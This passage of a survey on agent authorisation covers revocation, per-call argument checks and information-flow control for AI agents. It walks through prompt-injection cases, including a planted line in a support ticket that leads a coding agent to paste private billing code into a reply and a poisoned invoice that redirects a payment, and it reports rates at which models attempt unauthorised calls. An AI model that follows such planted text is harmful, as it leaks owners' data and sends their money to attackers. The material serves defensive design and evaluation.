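Some token designs make derived tokens easier to withdraw. With macaroons, for example, every token that the bug fixer narrows for a sub-agent keeps the original identifier, so the code host can refuse them all by blocking that identifier. A token from another company's authorisation server is not linked to the original in this way unless the two companies have built that link.

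A service often checks permission when a job enters the queue, and the worker that later carries it out does not check again, so the job can run after access has been withdrawn. Zhou and Zhang note that a queued message can also become invalid without any revocation, for instance because the recipient's contact details have changed. A second check just before sending could catch both problems.

### Why a stopped process proves little

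Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent's work can continue after the agent appears to have stopped. Before the shutdown, the agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

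The controller's information was accurate. The exit proved that one process had ended on one machine, and the revocation invalidated one token, which the worker didn't need. The confirmation meant only that a service had accepted a request to cancel. MCP's extension for long-running tasks treats cancellation as a change of status that may take time to take effect. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. These rules are reasonable because a service can't guarantee that it will stop a payment it has already sent.

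The software that runs an agent can have the same problem. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found cases where a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

### Taking access back after each subtask

A company has less to withdraw in an emergency if it revokes each permission as soon as the agent has finished with it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (June 2026) uses the title phrase for temporary access that an agent still has after the subtask that justified it is over. The paper presents PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes such access.

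Before the work starts, someone writes a contract for the task. It lists the permissions the agent has from the beginning, the ones it may ask for later, and the events that end them. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file, `api.py`, and its tests.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract doesn't allow this under any circumstances, so PORTICO refuses.
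3. It asks for access to a second file, `serialization.py`, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO gives it temporary handles, each of which works for one file and one kind of operation.
4. The agent reads and edits the second file through these handles.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO removes the handles from the tools that the model can choose.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects the request before anything changes.

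PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test it ran itself, so the model can't end or extend its access by claiming that a subtask is finished or unfinished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. Until a subtask ended, both systems made the same decisions, and the agent did equally well with either. After it ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old access, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate test of six forbidden file writes using old permissions, the comparison system carried out all six and PORTICO carried out none.

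These results confirm that PORTICO withdraws access correctly, but the comparison system had no way to refuse, so a clear difference between the two was to be expected. The results don't show how often an agent would reuse old access in ordinary work.

PORTICO also depends on a good contract and on every tool call going through PORTICO. In the tests, it handled one request at a time. If an agent makes several calls at once, one that PORTICO has already approved may still be running when the permission ends. The system would then have to check the handle again just before the call takes effect.

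### Retiring everything that came from one grant

PORTICO controls the tools of a single agent. Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, is for work spread across several services. It retires all the authority that came from one source, such as the developer's grant to her coding agent. Each source, called a root, has a version number.

1. A central ledger marks the current version of the developer's grant as retired. Nobody can now use that version to issue a token or authorise a sub-agent. The ledger also fixes the list of services and message channels that the shutdown must cover.
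2. Each service installs a "fence", a recorded point in its own log after which it rejects every request that relies on the retired version.
3. Each service looks for remaining carriers, such as queued jobs, timers and derived tokens. It closes each one or moves it to another valid grant. If it accepted a request before its fence, it issues a receipt for that request.
4. The services account for every message they sent one another under the old version. For each message, the recipient must show that it accepted it as a job it is tracking, rejected it, or let it expire.
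5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The fourth step is needed because the ticket system and the mail service could both correctly report no remaining work while a message was travelling between them.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | No listed service will accept another action under the retired grant, and receipts cover the earlier ones | Every service has installed its fence and closed its jobs |
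| Not quiescent | The verifier knows of something that remains open | A reply is still in the mail queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The ticket supplier hasn't replied |

Waiting longer never changes the second or third verdict to the first, because a supplier that hasn't replied for a week may still have a job scheduled for the next day.

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the protocol in 17 cases and recorded a trace of each. In the most informative ones, a worker had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began:

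| What the controller did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation and received confirmation | Went ahead in both cases |
| Also retired the grant in the ledger, but installed no fence | Went ahead in the only case |
| Also installed a fence | Rejected in both cases |

The fence still worked after a restart and when a process with an outdated copy of the records tried the action. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 traces that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide violations.

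The tests ran on local software without any outside provider, and the "actions" were harmless records. The results are good evidence that the rules work as intended and that cancelling a task or retiring its grant isn't enough without a fence. But they don't show that an existing mail service or code host could follow the protocol.

The protocol's main weakness is that it relies on every service to find its remaining work, install a fence and report accurately. If the ticket supplier can't do this, the verdict may remain indeterminate forever. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can solve this problem if a supplier with a delayed job looks exactly the same from outside as a supplier without one.

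The list of services must also be complete, because the guarantee doesn't cover a service the company forgot. Many companies would find this difficult, since even the agents on their employees' laptops are hard to track.

### Keeping work that another grant supports

A company can also withdraw too much. Suppose the developer and a colleague both let their own agents use a shared test agent, which passes its results to a reporting agent:

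```
company → developer's agent → test agent → reporting agent
company → colleague's agent → test agent
```

The developer now withdraws the grant from her agent to the test agent. A simple revocation system would cut off the test agent and everything after it, which would interrupt the colleague's work. Liu and colleagues define the agents that should lose access as follows:

```
cut off = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
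```

G is the network of grants and e is the grant that the developer withdrew. The function reach returns every agent that has an unbroken chain of grants from a trusted starting point. In this example, the test agent and the reporting agent both remain connected through the colleague, so nobody loses access.

Once the colleague's grant ends, both agents should lose access, even if the reporting agent belongs to another company. A system that withdraws access only within the developer's company would leave that agent's access in place.

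A system can also make a mistake when the developer and her colleague withdraw their grants together. Either withdrawal alone cuts off no agent, so a system that calculates the effect of each separately and combines the results would leave the test agent running. It has to remove both grants and then work out which agents are still connected. In tests on random networks, calculating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

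Liu and colleagues also replayed withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 of them, a shared agent still had support from another grant. VERA kept the agent authorised every time, while the rule that cuts off everything further along the chain never did. A rule that stopped at the company's boundary missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have crossed it. These counts contain many repeats, because Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 set-ups 20 times. The results also follow fairly directly from the definition, so the workflows are more useful as evidence that agents can share sub-agents this way in practice.

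VERA assumes that any one chain of grants is enough to authorize an action. A payment that two managers must both approve needs a different formula, because either manager should be able to stop it by withdrawing approval. VERA also relies on other systems to send notice of a withdrawal.

Zhu and Wang's protocol handles both kinds of rule and adds a condition for shared agents. If the test agent starts a job under the developer's grant and that grant is then retired, the colleague's permission to use the agent isn't enough for the job to continue. The service must authorise the same job again under the colleague's grant, without broadening the job. Otherwise the job could keep using the developer's retired authority under her colleague's name.

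### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

To make these decisions, a system needs to know who granted each permission. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, illustrate this with an agent that has scheduled a data export. Two companies can have exactly the same permissions today and need opposite answers after the same revocation:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
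| Who authorised agent 2? | Agent 1 | Agent 1 and, separately, the company |
| May agent 2 export the data now? | Yes | Yes |
| May it do so after the company revokes agent 1's grant? | No | Yes |

A system that stored only the answer in the second row couldn't work out the answer in the third. To handle revocation, a system must also store grants that make no difference to anyone's access today but determine who keeps access after a later revocation. A network of ten agents can have up to 45 such grants. If agents can grant permissions freely, the storage needed grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, whereas without revocation it grows only in proportion to their number.

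A database can easily store 45 yes-or-no facts. The risk is greater if a company relies on a language model's memory of earlier events. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models a short extract from the history of grants and asked about 16 pairs of cases like the one in the table. No model got both answers right in more than two pairs. When the models also received a correct "allow" or "deny" decision from a trusted source, each got 15 or 16 pairs right.

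The models lacked much of the history in the first condition and were practically given the answer in the second, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how well models reason about permissions. But in other tests, models answered incorrectly even when their notes contained enough information, so it is safer to let software with a complete record of grants make the decision.

### When the reason for access disappears

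Sometimes an agent should lose authority even though nobody has revoked it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that it can be trusted with a task. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests under normal market conditions. If prices suddenly become volatile, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent, its credentials and the company's policy have not changed. The system could then lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each order.

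Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number. Suppose the system approves an order under number 41 and puts it in a queue. The agent's limit then falls, and the number changes to 42. An enforcement point rejects the order before it reaches the broker because its number is out of date. The order then needs new approval under the current limit.

For the coding agent, a switch to a new model could trigger a reduction in its authority. The company might let the agent propose changes but not merge them until the new model has passed the same tests as the old one. This would address Kantara's concern about agents that gain new capabilities but keep their old permissions. An agent's authority can grow again when new evidence supports it, but never beyond the limit its principal has set.

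Shajari tested the system only for trading, using a simulated broker and scenarios written for the purpose. The tests included refusing a queued order after the agent's authority had shrunk. Shajari acknowledges that continuous authorisation is an older idea, and by 2004 research on "usage control" had covered permissions that can change during use. The link between permissions and evidence is new, but it is also the hardest part to use, because somebody has to decide which test results justify which permissions, and the system has to detect when those results no longer apply.

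### Effects that revocation can't undo

A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't reverse anything the agent did before the fences were in place. A customer can keep an email the agent sent, and if it contains a password, somebody has to change the password separately. Revoking the agent's access to a ticket doesn't remove the ticket's text from the model provider's records or from a saved transcript.

A company can sometimes make up for a completed action with another, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. Zhu and Wang treat the second action as separate work that needs its own authorisation. This matters in an emergency, because an agent that loses all its access halfway through a job can't correct what it has already done. If the coding agent loses access after changing the billing code but before changing the database the code relies on, a person or another agent needs enough access to finish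 or reverse the change.

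## Why can a valid credential still permit an unauthorised action?

Suppose the company has narrowed the coding agent's access as far as its services allow. The agent may read the billing repository, change one folder in it and send one reply to the customer who wrote ticket 311. The ticket contains a planted line asking whoever handles it to include the invoice calculation code "so that we can confirm the version". The agent has already read that code to fix the bug, and it pastes the code into its reply.

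The support system then checks the token. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired, the agent holds the matching key, the developer delegated the task, and the message is going to the right customer. The system sends the message with the company's private code in it, making the agent a confused deputy.

A valid credential can permit unauthorised actions for several reasons. Software may drop some of a grant's restrictions when it turns the grant into a credential. Several actions may each stay within a limit but together exceed it. Text from an outsider may also steer an action that the grant permits. A company that has fixed one of these problems may still have the others.

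### Restrictions lost on the way to the credential

Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The company's policy software correctly records both the summary and the recipient, but the software that issues credentials grants a general permission to send mail. If the agent then sends the summary to Bob, or sends Alice a different file, the mail service will still find the credential valid. Checking the signature more carefully can't prevent this, because the credential never specified which file the agent could send or to whom.

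Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

A valid credential can permit an unauthorised action when the credentials and rules that implement a policy allow more than the user approved. To implement the policy correctly, they must allow only effects that, when described in the policy's own terms, the policy permits. This mail system fails that condition because it allows delivery to Bob, which the policy does not permit. A system that blocked delivery to Bob and also some permitted messages would satisfy the condition, but it would do less useful work.

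Software can check the condition only if the policy and the description of each tool use a restricted formal language, and if everything the tool can do is monitored. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing "effect contracts", which list the data each tool operation may read or send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. These contracts need updating when a tool's behaviour changes, even if its name and inputs stay the same. For example, a spelling checker might start sending text to an outside company, which discloses data in a new way.

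Rich Authorization Requests and transaction tokens can carry details such as a recipient, which removes some of the problem at its source. MiniScope can't do this because it only selects from existing permissions. The condition also starts from the approved policy. The developer's instruction to "reply to the customer" didn't mention source code, so even a perfect translation of it would have allowed the agent to disclose the code.

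### Permitted actions that add up

In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two sub-agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but the user receives two items. A single agent can also exceed the user's limit by repeating an order whose confirmation never arrived.

Permitted steps involving access to information can also combine into an unauthorised action. The coding agent is allowed to read the billing code and write to the customer, and the attack in ticket 311 consists of those two steps in a row. A limit on the number of messages would not have prevented it, because one message was enough.

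### An outsider's text in a permitted action

An attack of this kind can work without any instruction from the attacker. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details for later. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag the account number.

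Restricting the form of outside text gives only limited protection. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for external release. An attacker can't hide a long instruction in one word, but that word determines whether confidential data leaves the company. The system must therefore also check whether the source has the authority to answer.

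### Checking the values in each call

One remedy is to check the arguments of every tool call, which are the values the model supplies, such as an amount or an account number. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes this from capability gating, which determines only which tools an agent can call. The study examined the public code of LangChain (with the related LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, all three limited the available tools, but none checked whether the values in a call were authorised. Their format checks could reject a malformed call but would accept any properly formed account number.

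This matters most for the Stripe toolkit because it handles money. A developer can restrict the toolkit's actions and the scope of its API key, but within those limits the toolkit sends Stripe whatever amount and customer the model chooses. The audit did not cover Stripe's servers, which may run further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic then built a control called ScopeGate, which checks each call in this order:

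1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the request must have a trusted identifier that helps prevent it from running twice.
5. If any check fails or causes an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

One demonstration used a scripted call to redirect a simulated shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the call by default, while ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the list of permitted accounts.

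ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, including misspelled tool names and invisible characters. An earlier version had failed one of these tests by accepting NaN ("not a number", a value programs use for undefined results) as a payment amount, because NaN never counts as greater than the ceiling. In another test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and kept trying for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls.

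The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate calls is much weaker. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in 20 would still allow all ten about 60% of the time.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports that, after reading planted text in a simulated environment, 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in an average of 60.3% of cases, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. These figures count attempts, not successful thefts, and one person designed the tests. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the call in 28.3% of cases when the planted text was a crude demand, and in every case when the text presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. A company that tests its agent only with crude attacks could therefore underestimate the risk.

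Checks on arguments can restore restrictions that a credential has lost. They can also stop an outsider's text from changing a value on the approved list. But someone has to know the right values in advance, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. That would exclude Progent when a model writes its rules. Setting values in advance this way is practical for a shop with one payout account, but not for a support agent that writes to new customers every hour.

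When nobody can list the permitted values in advance, software can check where a value came from, as Suresh and Gao's AgentCap does. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system whose rules can require that a value come from the user or from a named tool's output. For example, a rule could allow the agent to reply only to the address in the ticket system's customer record. If the agent needs a kind of call the original rules do not cover, a language model is used to decide whether to permit it. A separate monitor still checks each call, including whether it fits the remaining budget.

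In ticket 311, the agent wrote to the right customer but included the code in the body of the message. Requiring an approved recipient or a trustworthy source for the address would therefore not have prevented the leak. The body can't be checked against an approved list either, because nobody can list every acceptable reply.

### Reserving part of a shared limit

When a limit applies to the total of several actions, enforcing it requires a shared record of what the user's agents have already spent or used. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record as part of the Authority Protocol, a payment design from the identity company ChainIT. In its example, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Late in the month, when only $5,000 remains, two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at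 the same moment. Either payment would be within the limits, but together they would exceed the monthly one.

| | Separate checks | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | Sees $5,000 and passes | Reserves $4,000, leaving $1,000 |
| Proposal B | Also sees $5,000 and passes | Finds $1,000 and fails |
| Total paid | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The reservation works because the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the balance in between. The same method would let only one of the two sub-agents in Zhou and Zhang's paper reserve the single item.

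After reserving the money, the system issues a credential that works once, for one exact payment. The credential contains a digest, a short value calculated from the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount and other details. The software that submits the payment recalculates the digest from the actual instruction and blocks the payment if the two digests differ.

If the payment service doesn't answer in time, the protocol treats the outcome as unknown, and the software must find out what happened before it submits the payment again. Many services already recognise repeated requests by an unchanged identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat its request exactly. After a timeout, it might split the purchase in two or try another shop, and the service receiving the new order wouldn't recognise it as a repeat. They therefore suggest continuing to count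 the item against the limit until the outcome is known.

Blackburn and colleagues are executives at ChainIT, and they report no tests of the protocol. Reservation is an established technique in distributed systems, so it can very likely enforce a total. It is harder to make sure that every payment goes through the same record. If a sub-agent finds a company card saved in a browser, purchases it makes with that card won't count towards the limit.

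The policy also has to set the right total and specify which actions count towards it. Even then, reservation doesn't prevent outside text from steering a payment. A false invoice for $3,800 in the name of an approved supplier could pass if the payment details also matched the policy.

### Following data after the agent reads it

To stop the leak in ticket 311, the system has to track the billing code after the agent opens it. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as programs process it. An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label shows who may receive it. The ticket's text would be labelled untrusted, and the billing code would be labelled employees-only. Before the agent's reply was sent, software would check its labels and block it from going to a customer because it contained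 employees-only data.

CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this kind, divides the work between two language models. As Girrens and Wang explain, one model sees the user's request but no tool output, and writes a program to carry out the request. The other model interprets untrusted text but can't change that program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks both against a policy before each tool call.

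If the program for ticket 311 only extracted the error message and sent an acknowledgement, the planted line might corrupt the error message, but it could not add a step that opened the billing code.

CaMeL's policies can express detailed rules, but someone has to write them for each tool, and a mistake or omission weakens the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formally verified alternative, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences. The paper's own agent was tested only on banking tasks.

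Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a system from Microsoft in which the main model can keep planning as results arrive. This creates a difficulty, because once the model has read an untrusted email, the system must treat everything it does next as possibly under an attacker's influence. Fides avoids this where it can by hiding the text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

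1. The agent fetches the emails. Fides stores their text and gives the main model only a variable name, `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. The second model may answer only "yes" or "no".
3. The main model reads the answer and decides whether to continue.
4. The second model extracts the date and the participants, which Fides stores in another variable.
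5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

An attacker could still invent a meeting but would have little room to give the main model other instructions. Costa and colleagues think a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack, so they suggest a looser policy for such cases. This seems reasonable for a calendar event, but not for Zhou and Zhang's question about releasing a confidential draft. The tested version of Fides did not restrict the second model's answers this way.

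### How much work the checks prevent

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Suresh and Gao also used. These results are for GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with flow checks | Fides without flow checks | Fides with flow checks |
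|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The flow checks stopped every real attack even on the ordinary agent, so Fides's main advantage is that it completes more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four areas, Fides completed 50% of tasks and the ordinary agent with the same checks completed 42%, but the ordinary agent without any checks completed 84%. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised Fides's result for travel tasks from 41% to 68%, partly because it made better use of the hidden variables.

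Some of the losses would remain even with a perfect model. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy is supposed to prevent when the file is untrusted. Bug reports raise the same difficulty, since an agent can't fix a bug without letting the report influence its work.

The zero in the attack row also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will put the attack text. The comparison with an unprotected agent is out of date too. *APPA* (2026) reports that frontier models now resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without any added defence. Current models are still vulnerable to better attacks, however. In *APPA*'s own tests, between 30.0% and 39.5% of attacks succeeded when nothing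 enforced the policy.

The design of later systems affects how many tasks they can still complete. Girrens and Wang's SPA writes a complete plan before any tool runs and checks how data would flow through the plan. With these checks, no attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with follow-up requests from users, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss occurred because legitimate plans used untrusted tool results in protected actions. SPA also doesn't let the model revise a rejected plan, because an attacker might exploit repeated attempts.

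When a check blocks the agent, APPA offers permitted alternatives and can continue part of the work in an isolated branch. In one test setting, APPA completed between 69.2% and 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while one version of Fides completed between 35.8% and 45.0%. However, APPA's developers chose how to set up Fides, and they acknowledge that other policies might have given different results. Their tests of APPA without particular recovery methods are more informative, and show that much of the useful work depended on what the agent could do after a refusal. With one model, completion fell to 35.0% without the suggested alternatives and to 56.5% without branches, although no attacks succeeded in either case.

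These checks can also make agents more expensive to run. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies flow control to browser agents, estimates an average cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

### When labels spread too far

Suppose the developer's agent tries to tell the customer, "Your total was wrong because of a rounding error." It learned this from the private billing code, so a cautious system would label the sentence employees-only and block the reply. Researchers call this label creep. Anything that might depend on restricted data gets that data's label, and after a while the agent can do very little.

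*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent label creep. Each simulated task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Labels spread further when agents had to pass information through intermediaries. In a group of five agents with four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator instead of connecting agents directly raised the share of calls affected by the label by about five percentage points.

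Using more agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the spread of labels. But when every agent connects directly to every other, the number of links to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels safely. The simulation ran no language models and measured how far labels spread, not how many tasks failed.

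A more precise system could keep a label only if the restricted data affected the result. *Sightline* (2026) tests a way to estimate this. It reports that the method removed a larger share of label creep than the alternatives, and that a policy using its labels blocked all 34 attack calls. However, the method lost necessary labels in a small share of attack cases.

Better tracking can't resolve the rounding error example, because the sentence does depend on private code and the company may still want the customer to know it. Someone with authority over the code has to decide whether to release the explanation, either through a general rule or case by case.

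### What human approval adds

A person asked to approve an action can use knowledge that a policy lacks, such as whether an explanation reveals anything valuable. But people tend to stop reading approval requests if they come too often. NIST warned of this, and Anthropic found it among users of Claude Code. Costa and colleagues call it "confirmation fatigue", though they did not measure it.

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests, but most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. A company would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, which is hard to learn from ordinary use if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and may never notice a problem. Testing approvers' attention, as Hartman proposes, could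 help. For example, a company could insert harmless fake requests that a careful reader would refuse.

It is also difficult to ensure that the action taken is the one that was approved. Yu and colleagues' SUDP has the user sign a description of the exact operation, and the Authority Protocol does something similar for payments. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes a payment of $50,000 to a new supplier, which is outside its authority. The finance director and a second manager both approve the payment's digest. If someone then changes the supplier's bank account, the digest changes and the approvals no longer count.

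When an agent's payment needs two approvers, both must have the authority to make the payment themselves. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit, so its next payment to a new supplier also needs approval.

According to Blackburn and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's authorisation for a purchase in signed mandates and uses hashes to tie them to the contents of the transaction. If a mandate specified one keyboard, one seller and one price, an agent that bought something else would violate it. A user who wants the agent to buy any suitable keyboard for under $60 has to sign a broader mandate, and a dishonest product page could then influence which one the agent chooses.

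A signature alone doesn't prevent someone from using a mandate twice. Lan and co-authors proposed an addition to AP2 that checks a mandate's context and allows it to be used only once, even when several requests arrive at the same time. Debi and Zhu tested AP2 with prompt injection, and Mellafe Zuvic cites their work as a sign that payment protocols and consent records don't by themselves remove the risk of prompt injection.

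Tying an approval to an exact operation prevents restrictions from being dropped after the user has agreed, and making the approval single-use prevents the operation from being repeated under it. These measures are less effective against text that misleads the approver. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that a properly authorised person may approve a false invoice and that the payment may then be impossible to reverse. In ticket 311, the developer might stop the reply if she noticed the code in it. If she approved the reply without reading it, her signature would prove only that the system sent the message it had shown her.

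Users would have fewer requests to read if they approved a whole plan in advance. SPA produces a complete plan before it reads any outside text, but software, rather than the user, checks it. A developer could approve a plan to read the ticket, change the invoice folder and send a reply that contains no source code. Her approval would supply the restriction missing from her original instruction.

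But a plan made in advance has the same weakness as permissions written in advance, because many details of a bug fix appear only in the ticket. Prudentia, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval of an action. With it, the developer could let the error message guide changes to the code without also approving the reply.

A plan approved in advance, combined with flow labels, would suit the coding agent. The agent could then edit and test a disposable copy of the code without asking for further approval. It would ask the developer only before sending information from the private code to the customer, and would show her the final message with that information marked. She could allow the sentence about the rounding error and remove the code. She would get this request only if somebody had labelled the billing code as private and the label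 had stayed attached through every step up to the reply.

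## On which design principles do practitioners agree?

The people who design and recommend these mechanisms describe many of the same aims, although no mechanism protects the coding agent completely. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, lists ten. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The tenets apply to both companies' and consumers' agents. How a company applies them should depend on how risky its agents' transactions are, where the agents run and which data and tools they can use.

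### What NIST's tenets require

Biometric Update names impersonation, privilege creep, stolen credentials and prompt injection as the threats behind the tenets. It summarises the ten together, so these points, applied here to the coding agent, don't match them one to one:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for. The code host then can't mistake the bug fixer for the developer, as it does under impersonation.
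- The company can trace each agent to whoever launched it. An impostor that merely calls itself "bug-fixer" has no such link.
- Each agent has minimal access. This counters privilege creep, in which the bug fixer gains another repository with each job and never loses one.
- Access is temporary, so a stolen credential soon stops working.
- The company can revoke access if it discovers a theft before the credential expires.
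- People take part when the stakes rise. The developer might let the agent run tests alone but insist on seeing any message that contains private code, in case a ticket prompted it.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try. A malicious ticket may convince the model that it needs the whole customer list, but that doesn't change its permissions.
- Access decisions are deterministic, which means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. An attacker can't get a better answer by rewording the ticket.
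- The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter, so an agent under an attacker's influence can't hide what it did.

Stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of these principles. In ticket 311, delegation identifies the bug fixer to the support system as writing on the developer's behalf, and least privilege limits it to one customer. Separating policy from the model prevents the ticket from changing either limit, and a deterministic check applies both limits every time. The agent can still paste the invoice code into a permitted reply unless the policy also covers what the reply may contain.

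NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are the training and filters meant to keep a model from misbehaving. Dantuluri and Sundi explain that a filter misses some attacks and can't establish who delegated a task or withdraw a token. It is also slower than applying a policy. A full check by the guardrail model in their company's product takes about 190 milliseconds, while their test broker applied a policy in microseconds, not counting network delay.

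### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the tenets with Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements, Hartman's CB4A draft, the OpenID Foundation's March 2026 recommendations and Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, a design from a large identity and encryption vendor. NIST's column is based on Biometric Update's summary, and Entrust's column covers how agents get identities and credentials. A dash does not mean that the source rejects the principle.

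| Principle | NIST's tenets | Dantuluri and Sundi | CB4A | OpenID Foundation | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority traceable to a person | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Narrow access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Temporary credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens that are useless to a thief | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
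| Decisions enforced outside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Prompt revocation | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Records the agent can't alter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |

Temporary credentials have full support in every column, though their lifetimes vary widely. Entrust would issue a new credential for every session or action. The OpenID Foundation wants official guidance to set maximum lifetimes, because companies otherwise choose their own and some have chosen four months.

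The principles are least specific about revocation. NIST's tenets make access revocable, and Entrust's design lets a company cut off one agent without affecting the others, but neither sets a time limit for revocation to take effect. CB4A relies mostly on short-lived tokens. A company could therefore follow several of these lists and still let an agent make a hundred calls after its user has disconnected it.

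The sources also differ on who is accountable for an agent. Under NIST's tenets, it is whoever launched the agent; for Dantuluri and Sundi, the person who granted the authority; and for Entrust, an owner named in a registry. For the bug fixer, these could be an administrator, the developer and the head of another department. An investigator would probably want all three names, since the developer can explain the task but may not know how the agent was set up.

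The eight requirements don't explicitly include a separate identity for each agent, but the rule that ties a token to its holder can't work without one. The two sources differ more in their priorities, since the OpenID Foundation calls separate identities its most important recommendation, while Dantuluri and Sundi rank enforcement outside the model first. The foundation is worried that investigators can't tell a person's actions from an agent's, and Dantuluri and Sundi are worried about an attacker who already controls the model. A separate identity does little to stop that attacker. If an agent uses a developer's login, an investigator sees only the developer's name, even with a policy check in place.

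### What a separate identity permits

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't settle whose permissions it should have. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes deciding by whether the work is for the company as a whole or a single employee.

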